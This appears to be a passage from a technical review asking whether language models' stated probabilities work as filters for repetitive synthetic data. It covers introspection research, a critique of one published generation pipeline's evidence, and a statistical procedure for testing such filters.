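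Some researchers have directly tested whether a model can predict its own behavior, usually by comparing its predictions with those of another model that has the same information. If the first model predicts its own behavior better, it may have access to something that an outside observer lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed.

On the positive side, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers. These models predicted the properties better than other models trained on the same behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that rules out guesswork more firmly. Researchers trained models to have random preferences, such as how much weight to put on each feature of an option, and asked about those weights in a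 separate conversation. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones that drove the models' choices. For reports from models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about likely preferences can't explain the result.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether models know their own output distributions. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two possible actions and had each model reason through every dilemma ten times to measure how its choices were distributed. They then asked each model to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were, so it had some information about where its reasoning would lead. Across all the tasks, which also included predicting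 a word near the start of their own responses, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

Naphade and colleagues also show how such knowledge could arise without sampling. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. After training, the model was better at naming the assigned word when asked what its first word would be, even though the training data did not include that question. Training that changes a model's behavior can therefore also change its predictions of that behavior. If the same holds for mode collapse, a model could learn to overuse an idea and, at the same time, learn that it overuses it. In this experiment, however, the model could choose only among 50 words.

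A model's explanations can also carry information about its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation of the same answer by a model from a different family did.

The negative result that bears most directly on token probabilities comes from Song and Mahowald (2025). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* asked 21 open models about grammar and likely next words, and compared their responses with the probabilities they assigned to the text. A model's responses predicted its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether text they had generated was sampled at a high or low temperature. They did no better than chance, and no better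 than other models judging the same text.

Training may help a model predict its own outputs without giving it any special access to its output distribution. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models to predict how they would respond if a prompt changed. Both improved on new cases, but each could predict the other just as well after training on the same data.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran the broadest test, with nine evaluations of behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When a model read only a description of a situation, its prediction of how often it would behave that way had an average correlation of 0.04 with its actual behaviour. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The same model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with its own behaviour at 0.28, and other models' predictions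 about themselves correlated with it at 0.35. Frontier models showed the same pattern.

Part of this conflict may come from differences in what counts as self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* notes an argument that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model is most similar to itself. If so, a model could predict itself fairly well without examining its own workings. The tasks also differ. Most of the positive results involve a choice between a few options, a single word, or a preference that training had just instilled, and none involves how often a model produces a paragraph-length idea.

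The packaging filter may not need special access, because its main prompt asks what another language model would produce, and good general knowledge of how such models behave would be enough to answer that. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that models have some of this knowledge. But averaging the measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.53, about twice the correlation for any of the model's statements about itself or about AI in general.

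### Training a model to sample what it states

Researchers can also reduce the mismatch between describing and sampling by changing the model's behavior to fit the stated distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked for one flip, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678.

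Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and subtracts the group's average from each score. Answers with a positive result become more likely. But correct sampling is a property of the whole group. If every answer gets the same group score, subtracting the average leaves them all at zero, and the model learns nothing.

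Arabi and colleagues instead score each answer by how rare or common it is among the others:

Aᵢ = 2 × (q(xᵢ) − p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

Here q(xᵢ) is the probability that the prompt specifies for answer xᵢ, and p̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of the other answers in the group that match xᵢ. Suppose the prompt specifies heads with probability 0.3, and a group of 64 answers contains 43 heads and 21 tails. For each heads answer, 42 of the other 63 are also heads, so its score is 2 × (0.3 − 0.667) = −0.73. Each tails answer scores 2 × (0.7 − 0.317) = 0.77. Training therefore makes tails more likely, and the scores move toward zero as the shares approach the specified probabilities.

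After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the probability of heads for the extreme coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times too high. The researchers measured the overall error by total variation distance, minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance.

| Method | Error on five unfamiliar types of distribution | Score on a test of following instructions |
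|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.512 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 0.512 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.406 | 0.281 |
| Arabi and colleagues' method | 0.376 | 0.528 |

The gain was larger on familiar types of distribution, where the error fell by 79%. In a separate run, the researchers trained the model on survey answers and draws from an urn. This cut the error by 80% to 92% on new prompts of both kinds, and by 61% to 72% on book preferences, a task absent from training. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 2.1 points.

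Verbalized sampling did poorly here because the probabilities the model wrote were no better than its samples. The written probabilities had a median distance of 0.71 from the target, even though the model could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters. So the advantage that Jang and colleagues found for describing a distribution over sampling from it doesn't extend to every small model and every way of asking.

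The method doesn't yet apply to open-ended text. All the experiments used a finite set of outcomes, and most of the prompts specified the target probabilities. In the task closest to free text, the model had to construct valid pairs of siblings from a description of families, and training cut the error by 35% to 47%. For free text, Arabi and colleagues propose representing the target by example responses and replacing exact matches with a measure of similarity. Training would then depend on how well that measure matches different descriptions of the same idea.

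## What has the score added when used as a filter?

Lingo and Chhajer's pipeline appears to be the only published one that discards generated text based on the probability the model states for it. The direct evidence on such filters therefore comes from their experiments, in which the filter is one of three parts.

### The pipeline

The full system, Dynamic Context Evolution, works through 200 batches. Each batch has four steps:

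1. The program writes a new prompt. It lists the ten most recently accepted ideas and five ideas from the most crowded regions of the embedding space, all of which the model should avoid, and shows how many ideas each category has.
2. The model writes five ideas, each with a stated probability.
3. The program discards every idea with a stated probability of 0.10 or more.
4. The program embeds the remaining ideas and discards any whose cosine similarity to a stored idea is 0.85 or more. It stores the rest. This step is semantic deduplication.

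The prompt also rotates through four instructions: fill neglected categories, reverse the assumptions behind recent ideas, borrow from distant industries such as aerospace, or meet an extreme constraint, such as packaging that costs nothing to produce. The instruction about neglected categories becomes less useful as a run goes on, because the model makes up its own category names. The 950 ideas accepted in one run had 707 different categories, so almost every category looked neglected.

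### The overlap between the two filters

Lingo and Chhajer's main argument for the probability filter is that it removes different ideas than deduplication does. They worked out which ideas each filter would reject from the 1,000 packaging ideas in the centroid test, which the model had written with both filters off.

| | Not a near-duplicate | Near-duplicate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 (filter keeps) | 144 | 4 | 148 |
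| 0.10 or above (filter rejects) | 826 | 26 | 852 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Of the 852 ideas that the probability filter would reject, 826 (96.9%) were not near-duplicates. The paper concludes that the filter targets ideas that are "predictable but distinct", which deduplication would let through.

However, 97.0% of all the ideas were not near-duplicates. Rejecting 852 ideas at random would remove, on average, 826.4 that were not near-duplicates, and the filter removed 826. The percentage also could barely have varied. Even if the filter had caught all 30 near-duplicates, 822 of its 852 rejections (96.5%) would have been distinct ideas.

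In Lingo and Chhajer's table, the probability filter would reject 26 of the 30 near-duplicates, although they write that it would accept almost all of them. Rejecting 26 isn't a sign of skill, since random rejection would catch 25.6 on average.

The odds of being a near-duplicate are 1.13 times as high among the rejected ideas as among the kept ones, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 3.3. The data are therefore consistent with the two filters being unrelated, but also with a moderate link in either direction. Even if the score removes different ideas than deduplication does, that isn't evidence that it works, because random removal would do the same. The only evidence that the 826 ideas are predictable is the high scores the model gave them, and the only independent check on those scores is their weak correlation with centroid distance.

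### Why almost every idea passed

The full system accepted 950 of 1,000 ideas, and the version that kept its prompts fixed accepted 943. If the probability filter had also rejected 85% of the ideas in a real run, about 144 would have passed.

According to the paper's cost section, there were 1,000 candidates before filtering, generated in 200 batches of five. This rules out the explanation that the program left rejected ideas out of the count and kept generating until it had enough.

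The filter comes with an instruction to generate ideas with probabilities below 0.10, and this instruction is the more likely cause. The model followed it, so the filter had almost nothing left to remove.

The test of the deduplication threshold suggests that the score added little as a filter. When Lingo and Chhajer raised that threshold from 0.85 to 0.95, so that deduplication rejected only the closest matches, 999 of 1,000 ideas passed. The design of the test implies that the probability filter was on at its default setting. If so, it rejected at most one idea in that run.

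The paper's other figures fit this. It gives a deduplication rejection rate for six runs, covering two domains and two models, and in each run that rate accounts for every rejected idea. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, the version without changing prompts accepted 699 ideas and had a reported deduplication rate of 30.1%. These rates might include a few ideas that the probability filter removed. But for packaging ideas from GPT-5 mini, even the total rejection rate was only 5.7% without changing prompts and 5.0% with them.

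So the experiments at the default threshold mostly test the instruction in the prompt, which is steering. They say little about filtering.

It is harder to tell whether the instruction changed the ideas or only the stated probabilities. Scoring the same ideas under both prompts would separate the two, but the paper doesn't include that test. Without the instruction, 30 of 1,000 packaging ideas were near-duplicates of earlier ones. With the instruction and a fixed prompt, deduplication rejected 57. This hints that only the probabilities changed, since a model that had moved to rarer ideas should have repeated itself less. But each count comes from a single run, and the next set of results points the other way.

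### Taking the system apart

Lingo and Chhajer ran the packaging prompt with different parts of the system switched on. They measured the collapse rate, the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that are near-duplicates of ideas from the first 50. They also used a clustering program to count groups of similar ideas, and calculated a diversity score for each batch. "Retention" is the last batch's score as a percentage of the first batch's.

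| Parts switched on | Runs | Collapse rate | Retention | Groups after 200 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.6 ± 2.0% | 20.4 ± 6.1% | 2, 14 and 17 |
| Probability filter | 2 | 3.2 ± 1.2% | 22.4 ± 1.3% | 14 |
| Deduplication | 1 | 0% | 26.1% | 9 |
| Probability filter and deduplication | 3 | 0% | 22.1 ± 2.7% | 2 |
| Changing prompts | 1 | 2.8% | 24.7% | 17 |
| Changing prompts and deduplication | 1 | 0% | 25.8% | 19 |
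| All three | 3 | 0% | 23.6 ± 3.5% | 18, 18 and 17 |

The ± figures are standard deviations between runs. Where the table gives a single number of groups, it comes from one run.

In one comparison, the collapse rate fell from 5.6% to 3.2% when only the filter was switched on, or from about 14 late repeats per run to 8 if all 250 late ideas count. Chance could explain a gap of this size, since one condition had three runs and the other had two. If the effect is real, it probably comes from the added instruction, because the filter itself removed so little.

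Deduplication brings the collapse rate to zero. That result was guaranteed if both calculations used the same embeddings, because deduplication rejects any idea with a similarity of 0.85 or more to a stored one, and the collapse rate counts ideas with a similarity above 0.85 to early ones. A more informative check used a second embedding network, and the rate was still zero. But the version with no parts switched on had a rate of only 0.8% on that network, so there was little collapse to prevent. Since deduplication already gives a rate of zero on both measures, the score filter can't lower it further.

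The number of groups depended mainly on the changing prompts. Every version that used them ended with 17 to 19 groups, with or without the probability filter. The versions without them ended with 2 to 17.

Retention wasn't higher with the filter either. It was 23.6% for the full system and 25.8% for the same system without the filter, although the second figure comes from a single run and the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. Lingo and Chhajer concede that the full system's lead over the version with none of its parts isn't statistically significant (p = 0.50). Their test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, couldn't have found significance with only three pairs of runs, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 0.25.

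For one random seed, they recalculated the scores with the second embedding network. Adding the filter lowered retention in all three matched pairs: from 32.7% to 28.0% with no other parts, from 27.2% to 19.7% alongside deduplication, and from 31.4% to 28.7% alongside deduplication and changing prompts. With the pipeline's own embeddings, the full system scored 28.5% on that seed, compared with 25.8% without the filter. The choice of embedding network can therefore change whether the filter appears to raise or lower retention.

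The experiments on exam questions and creative writing prompts don't show how much the filter or its instruction contributed, because neither included a version with deduplication alone. For exam questions, retention rose from 16.8% with none of the method's parts to 25.0% with the filter and deduplication. For creative writing prompts, it rose from 16.7% to 25.9%. Both gains are larger than any for packaging.

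### A diversity score that contains the stated probability

The score behind these retention figures is called Effective Diversity Volume. For a batch of n accepted ideas, it is

EDV = (1/n) Σ (1 − Pᵢ) × dᵢ

where Pᵢ is the idea's stated probability and dᵢ is its cosine distance from the nearest stored idea. The score is high when ideas have low stated probabilities and lie far from earlier ones.

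Filtering out ideas with a high P therefore raises the average score whether or not P carries any information. Suppose two ideas are each 0.5 from their nearest neighbours and have stated probabilities of 0.45 and 0.03. Their average score is 0.38. Discarding the first idea raises the average by 28%, to 0.485, even if the probabilities were random numbers.

This problem affects retention less because retention is a ratio, so the average stated probability roughly cancels out if it stays the same throughout a run. In a filtered run where every accepted idea has a stated probability below 0.10, the factor 1 − P lies between 0.90 and 1 and can change the ratio by at most about 11%. Retention in such a run therefore depends almost entirely on embedding distance.

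The stated probabilities can drift during an unfiltered run. If their average rose from 0.15 in the first batch to 0.35 in the last, retention would fall by about a quarter even if the distances stayed the same. Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered runs may therefore reflect how the model uses the probability scale.

Both parts of the score come from inside the pipeline, so Lingo and Chhajer recalculated it with the second embedding network. This replaced the distances but kept the stated probabilities. On the new embeddings, the version with no parts switched on had the highest retention of all seven, which they attribute to its low starting value. Because this measure can rank the most repetitive method first, it is weak evidence for or against the filter.

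### The strictest threshold

The best evidence for the filter comes from a test of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Ideas accepted out of 1,000 | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 564 | 31.4% |
| 0.10 | 950 | 28.5% |
| 0.20 | 941 | 27.0% |

Retention rises as the threshold gets stricter, and Lingo and Chhajer take this to confirm that removing "obvious" ideas makes the remaining set more diverse. The result at 0.05 deserves the most weight, because it is the only reported setting at which the filter removed many ideas. If deduplication removed about 50 ideas there, as it did at 0.10, the filter removed nearly 390. The rise in retention from 0.20 to 0.10 can't be an effect of filtering, because the looser threshold accepted fewer ideas.

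The gain at a threshold of 0.05 is 2.9 percentage points, based on one run per threshold. Other results indicate how much such figures vary by chance. The default settings gave 28.5% retention in this test and 27.1% in another. Changing the share of batches devoted to broad exploration gave retention between 22.2% and 30.0%, with no consistent trend. The run at the default threshold also used a favourable seed. The average over three seeds is 23.6%, which implies about 21% for the other two.

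Some gain would also be expected just from storing fewer ideas. The score uses the distance to the nearest stored idea, and 564 ideas have more space between them than 950, so removing ideas at random would have the same effect. The size of the effect depends on how many independent directions the ideas vary in. For ideas spread evenly over ten dimensions, storing 564 instead of 950 would raise the typical nearest cosine distance by about 11%, which would take retention from 28.5% to 31.6%. With twenty dimensions, retention would reach 30.0%. Nobody has measured the number of dimensions for packaging ideas, but removing ideas at random could produce the observed 31.4%.

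### Training a classifier on the results

The pipeline is meant to produce training data, so Lingo and Chhajer also trained a text classifier on the ideas to predict the category that the generating model had assigned. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of a category's items that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category.

In five of six comparisons, F1 was lower with the filter and deduplication on than with all of the system's parts off. On packaging with all categories, it fell from 15.2% to 6.2%, while the full system reached 30.5%. On exam questions, the full system scored 1.2%, against 33.2% with all parts off, until deduplication was loosened to keep more examples.

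These results are weak evidence against the filter. The training sets differed in size, and again no version used deduplication alone. Each classifier was also tested on held-out ideas generated by the same method as its training set, so the test was easier when those ideas were repetitive. A common test set from outside the pipeline would have been more useful.

### Lists with and without probabilities

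Most of the filter's effect at the default threshold came from the prompt, so comparisons between prompts that do and don't request probabilities are also relevant. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 competition maths questions per prompting method, had another model solve them, and trained three small Qwen models on the results. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was 32.8% without this training, 34.3% after training on questions from plain lists, and 36.1% when the lists had included probabilities. The version with probabilities did better for all six combinations of question writer and trained model.

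They also found a benefit on 40 questions with many right answers, such as the one about US states. Averaged over eight models, the KL divergence between the answers' frequencies and their frequencies in web text fell from 4.27 with plain lists to 3.50 with probabilities.

Later comparisons are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* also tests the simple request for all possible answers and the original verbalized sampling format on 92 open-ended questions. The table compares each format with and without probabilities, at 100 answers per question. Coverage is the total quality score of the distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total.

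| Model and format | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, simple format | 16.17 | 14.46 |
| Llama 8B, original format | 14.86 | 15.31 |
| GPT-4o, simple format | 16.47 | 13.09 |
| GPT-4o, original format | 11.05 | 11.12 |

Asking for probabilities reduced coverage by about a tenth for Llama and a fifth for GPT-4o in the simple format, but made almost no difference in the original format. Each model did best with the simple format without probabilities.

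The newest comparison, *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses stronger models and many more samples than earlier ones. It tests plain lists and verbalized sampling on chat requests, stories and captions for an image generator, with 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and 512 from the open models GPT-OSS 120B and Inkling. It measures diversity with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively different responses in a set, and counts only responses that reach 95% of the average quality of ordinary single answers.

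| Model | Chat: list | Chat: with probabilities | Stories: list | Stories: with probabilities | Images: list | Images: with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.87 | 4.10 | 5.65 | 6.91 | 6.78 | 3.58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.19 | 5.11 | 6.63 | 8.18 | 5.86 | 3.78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.27 | 7.49 | 3.90 | 6.43 | 10.76 | 6.10 |
| Inkling | 13.69 | 4.15 | 3.71 | 6.71 | 11.50 | 4.20 |

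Plain lists performed best on chat and images with every model, while verbalized sampling performed best on stories. Geng and colleagues tuned the number of responses per list and collected far more responses in total than earlier work did, and they suggest this is why lists did better than before.

The story results may have more to do with length than with probabilities. The verbalized sampling prompt set a target of 400 words, because without one the models wrote single-sentence snippets. The list prompt, as printed, has no such target. With Opus, 47% of the stories from verbalized sampling met the quality standard, compared with 19% from lists. Before the quality check, lists were more diverse than verbalized sampling for three of the models and equally diverse for GPT-5.5.

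The chat and image results don't isolate the effect of the probabilities either. The list prompt called for "meaningfully distinct" responses, while the verbalized sampling prompt called for random samples from the full distribution. For Inkling, the lists were also four times as long. But anyone choosing between the two prompts as written would get more variety from the list prompt on these tasks.

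None of these comparisons used the numbers to select anything. Geng and colleagues state that they discarded the probabilities after reading the responses.

### Selecting by the number or at random

In Zhang and colleagues' simulated conversations about donating to charity, one version of the program picked replies by stated probability and the other picked them at random.

If the stated probabilities matched how often real people would give each reply, picking by them should make the simulated donations more realistic. The researchers measured realism by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations. This gap averaged 0.390 for single replies, 0.287 for plain lists, 0.246 for picks by stated probability and 0.198 for random picks. Random picks did better with all nine models. The average error for individual conversations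 was almost the same, at 0.628 for picks by stated probability and 0.625 for random picks.

The two versions also differed in the number of candidates, which could explain the gap. Picking likely replies more often also differs from discarding replies, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a filter. It does show that a pipeline can elicit probabilities without using them and still produce the better result.

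Geng and colleagues based their own method on random selection. The model first names a few decisions that will shape the response, such as a story's setting and narrator. For each decision, it lists about two dozen options or more, and an external random number generator picks one with equal chances. Later options depend on earlier picks. With Opus, this method gave diversity scores of 13.12 for chat, 11.84 for stories and 10.03 for images, higher than either kind of list. It also scored highest with the other three models.

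The random number generator was essential. When Opus chose from its own list of options instead, the score for chat fell from 10.61 to 5.34 in a smaller test with 128 responses, because the model kept choosing options near the middle of the list. The method never needed an estimate of how typical an option was.

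## How can a filter based on stated probabilities be tested before use?

A developer can test a filter by comparing its scores with labels from another source, which takes a few hundred labelled outputs. Checking only the finished dataset doesn't show whether the scores are good, because a pipeline can give the same result with useless ones. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* in which four of five responses share a wrong answer and one is right. If the right response has a score of 2 and each wrong one a score of 1, the ranking is perfect, yet the wrong answer wins a weighted vote by 4 to 2, and it would also win if the scores were shuffled.

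### Labelling a sample

The developer should first specify what typicality is measured against. This should be the model's own answers to the pipeline's prompt if the aim is less repetition, or human judgement if the aim is to surprise people. Both have weaknesses, but the scoring question and the labels should at least use the same reference.

The next step is to take a random sample of outputs before any filtering and label each one as obvious or not. For example, an idea could count as obvious if it appears in at least 3 of 200 other runs of the prompt. The labeller must not be the model that wrote the scores, and shouldn't see the scores. Two people or models should label part of the sample independently, because random labelling errors pull the AUC towards 0.5 and can make a good filter look weak.

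### Scoring the same outputs twice

The original scores come from the call that produced the outputs, with the pipeline's prompt unchanged. The same model should then score each output again in a fresh conversation, without the other outputs or any instruction to be unusual.

The original scores show how the filter would perform in practice. The separate scores are not influenced by earlier entries in the list or by limits such as "less than 0.10", which Zhang and colleagues include in one version of their prompt. If the separate scores rank the outputs much better, the extra call may be worth making.

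The two kinds of score need separate thresholds. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang also had models rate the correctness of answers placed in the prompt. When the answer was the model's own, its average confidence changed by at most 0.022. When the answers came from elsewhere, models gave correct ones only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones. Kim and Kang recommend calibrating such checks on answers from the same source and setting thresholds with the same prompt that will be used in practice. By the same reasoning, a filter that works on a model's own ideas needs to be tested again before it screens another model's.

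### Measuring the AUC within each prompt

Suppose a pipeline produces both exam questions and packaging ideas, and most of the obvious outputs are exam questions. A model that gives every exam question 0.30 and every packaging idea 0.05 would have a high AUC across the whole sample. But the filter would delete all the exam questions, because the scores don't distinguish between outputs of the same kind.

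Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two questions and ten responses to each. For the first question, nine responses are correct and all ten score 1. For the second, one response is correct and all ten score 0. The AUC is 0.9 across all 20 responses but 0.5 within each question. They therefore compare only responses to the same question. For typicality, the developer calculates the AUC separately for each prompt that produced both obvious and non-obvious outputs, then averages the results. If the pipeline rotates through several instructions, each version counts as a separate prompt.

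A model's ratings can track quality much less closely among responses to the same prompt than they do overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate the quality of responses to 5,000 prompts. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Results can also vary by subject, so a filter that tests well on packaging ideas may not work on exam questions. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) describes a model whose confidence predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science.

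The AUC within single calls is also worth calculating. If a model ranks the five ideas within a call well but ranks ideas from different calls poorly, it probably uses the scale differently from call to call. Discarding the highest-scored ideas in each call may then work better than a fixed threshold.

### What a given AUC achieves

Suppose 20% of outputs are obvious and the filter discards the half with the highest scores. Assume that the scores of the other outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of the obvious outputs follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The share of obvious outputs that remains can be calculated in four steps, here for AUCs of 0.52 and 0.80:

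1. The AUC determines the shift. Since AUC = Φ(d/√2), d is 0.071 for an AUC of 0.52 and 1.190 for 0.80.
2. The threshold t has to leave half of all outputs below it, so 0.2 × Φ(t − d) + 0.8 × Φ(t) = 0.5. This gives t = 0.014 and t = 0.212.
3. The share of obvious outputs that pass the filter is Φ(t − d), which is 0.477 and 0.164.
4. Obvious outputs then make up 0.2 × 0.477 / 0.5 = 19.1% of what remains in one case, and 0.2 × 0.164 / 0.5 = 6.6% in the other.

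For 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are obvious, the results are:

| Filter | Obvious outputs kept | Other outputs kept | Share obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| AUC of 0.52 | 95 | 405 | 19% |
| AUC of 0.80 | 33 | 467 | 7% |
| Perfect order | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The published packaging test implies an AUC of about 0.52. A filter that weak discards 395 outputs that aren't obvious and removes only about five more of the obvious ones than a random filter would.

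Landesberg measures such results using "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a score achieves. Here, recovery is about 5% for an AUC of 0.52 and 67% for an AUC of 0.80.

The random filter must reject the same share of outputs as the score-based filter, and the developer should run it many times to see how much its results vary. In this example, about 95% of random filters would keep between 88 and 112 obvious outputs. If the score-based filter kept 95, that would be no evidence that the scores help remove obvious outputs, but if it kept 33, that would be very strong evidence.

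### How many outputs to label

The number of independent outputs needed to detect a correlation ρ is approximately

n = ((1.960 + 0.842) / artanh ρ)² + 3

The 1.960 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.05, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists (80% power). Applying artanh to the correlation makes its sampling error nearly independent of ρ. For a correlation of 0.065, the size found for packaging ideas, artanh ρ is 0.0651 and n is about 1,860. If each call produces five ideas, and 30% of the variation in both the scores and the typicality measure is between calls, n rises to about 2,500.

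There is little reason to run a test that large, because a correlation of 0.065 is too weak to be useful. The sample only needs to be large enough to detect a filter worth having. When 20% of the outputs are obvious, the number required for 80% power is roughly

N = 2.80² / (1.92 × (AUC − 0.5)²)

where 1.92 is 12 × 0.2 × 0.8. This gives about 10,200 outputs for an AUC of 0.52, but only about 410 for 0.60 and 100 for 0.70.

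With 400 labelled outputs, the 95% interval around an AUC near 0.5 is about ±0.07, so a result of 0.52 would rule out an AUC of 0.80 but not 0.55. Because outputs from the same call may be similar, the developer can calculate the interval by resampling whole calls, as Landesberg did with whole prompts.

### Setting the threshold

The developer should divide the labelled sample into two halves, keeping all outputs from the same call together. The developer can then use one half to choose a threshold that either rejects a certain share of outputs or brings the share of obvious outputs below a target, and use the other half to test that threshold unchanged. Trying many thresholds and reporting the best one on the same data would exaggerate the filter's performance.

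This works only if the scores take enough different values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* examines this problem for confidence that a classification is correct, not for typicality. In one test, Qwen3-32B classified 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. It gave only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%.

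A program that rejected the least confident 23.6% of answers was right on 97.9% of the rest. To reach 98% accuracy, it had to reject 39.7% of answers, because no threshold rejected a share between those two.

Confidence scores that take only a few values also distort a common summary of performance, the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy on the remaining answers against the share rejected. A larger area under the curve is better. Such scores give the curve only a few real points, and joining them with straight lines adds thresholds that don't exist, so the study recommends drawing steps instead. One method in the study used the agreement among four sampled answers as its confidence score. It ranked first of five methods with straight lines (an area of 0.808) but last with steps (0.683).

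The proposed remedy uses the token probabilities of the digits. If the model writes "95", the program calculates

score = 10 × (average first digit) + (average second digit)

where each average weights the possible digits by their probabilities. Suppose the first digit is 9 with a probability of 0.8 and 8 with 0.2, and the second is 5 with 0.7 and 0 with 0.3. The score is then 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. Another answer might also read "95" but have a probability of 0.95 for the 9 and 0.05 for the 8, which gives 93.0. The two answers are no longer tied.

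On SST-2, the remedy raised the number of different values from 8 to 630, and the program had to reject only 28.1% of answers to reach 98% accuracy. Across four datasets, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The AUC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the remedy makes thresholds more flexible but hardly improves the ranking.

The formula could fail for typicality scores near 0.10 because it treats the two decimal digits as independent. It does this because standard programming interfaces return probabilities for the second digit only after the first digit that the model wrote. This matters little at 95%, but suppose a model is evenly split between 0.09 and 0.10. The average first digit is 0.5, which contributes 0.05 to the score. If the model writes 0.10, the second digit adds 0 and the score is 0.05. If it writes 0.09, the second digit adds 0.09 and the score is 0.14.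 The correct average is 0.095 in both cases, but a threshold of 0.10 would keep one idea and discard the other based only on which number the model wrote. Running the model once for each likely first digit would avoid the error.

Changing the scale may help when token probabilities aren't available. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used only 15 to 28 different values when stating confidence from 0 to 100. The three most common values made up 78% to 92% of answers. Confidence distinguished right from wrong answers somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20. Nobody has shown that this scale is also better for typicality, but a developer can easily test both scales.

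Another option is to ask which of two outputs is more predictable. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses instead of scoring each one, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. GPT-5 was comparing quality, not predictability, and the gain didn't always carry over to choosing among four responses.

### Why recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

If a model's probabilities are too high, a developer can fit a curve that converts them into realistic frequencies. For example, the curve might turn 0.45, 0.20 and 0.03 into 0.05, 0.02 and 0.001. This improves calibration, but the curve always rises, so the order of the outputs stays the same, and so does the AUC.

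Discarding the half of outputs with the highest stated probabilities removes the same outputs before and after recalibration. A fixed threshold of 0.10 may remove different outputs after recalibration, but only because it corresponds to a different threshold on the original scale.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make the same argument for systems that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They also warn that sorting scores into a few bins improves calibration but makes the choice among outputs in the same bin random. Landesberg applied increasing functions to the scores that five models gave to responses. This raised the overall correlation with the reference scores by 23% on average but hardly changed recovery.

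Fitting a separate curve for each prompt can reorder outputs from different prompts, but not outputs from the same prompt. Improving the order within a prompt's outputs requires new information, such as scores from another model or an average over several calls. In the classification study, averaging the stated confidence from four calls raised the AUC from 0.661 to 0.678, but cost about four times as much as a single call.

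### Comparing alternatives at the same cost

A filter that discards half of the outputs doubles the cost of each one it keeps. Lingo and Chhajer report a cost of $0.50 per 1,000 ideas, so 1,000 filtered ideas would cost about $1.00. The same money would pay for 2,000 ideas generated without stated probabilities, from which a program could remove near-duplicates and keep the 1,000 that differ most from one another. The program could compare the ideas using embeddings, which cost less than a cent per 1,000 ideas.

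As another alternative, the developer can use repeated sampling, grouping the 2,000 ideas by concept and keeping one from each group, starting with the smallest groups. This directly counts how often the model produces each concept, but deciding which ideas match may require more model calls. The developer should include those calls, and any separate scoring calls, in the total compute. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* suggests prompting the model for all possible answers as a baseline that uses less compute.

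The last test is to use the data for its final purpose. If the outputs will train a classifier, the developer should train one version on the filtered set, one on a randomly filtered set and one on the set from each alternative. All the classifiers should be evaluated on the same test set from outside the pipeline. The training sets should be the same size, because size alone can matter a great deal. When Lingo and Chhajer loosened deduplication for exam questions, the training set grew from 54 to 164 examples and the classifier's F1 rose from 12.7% to 44.9%.

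### Signs of a failing filter

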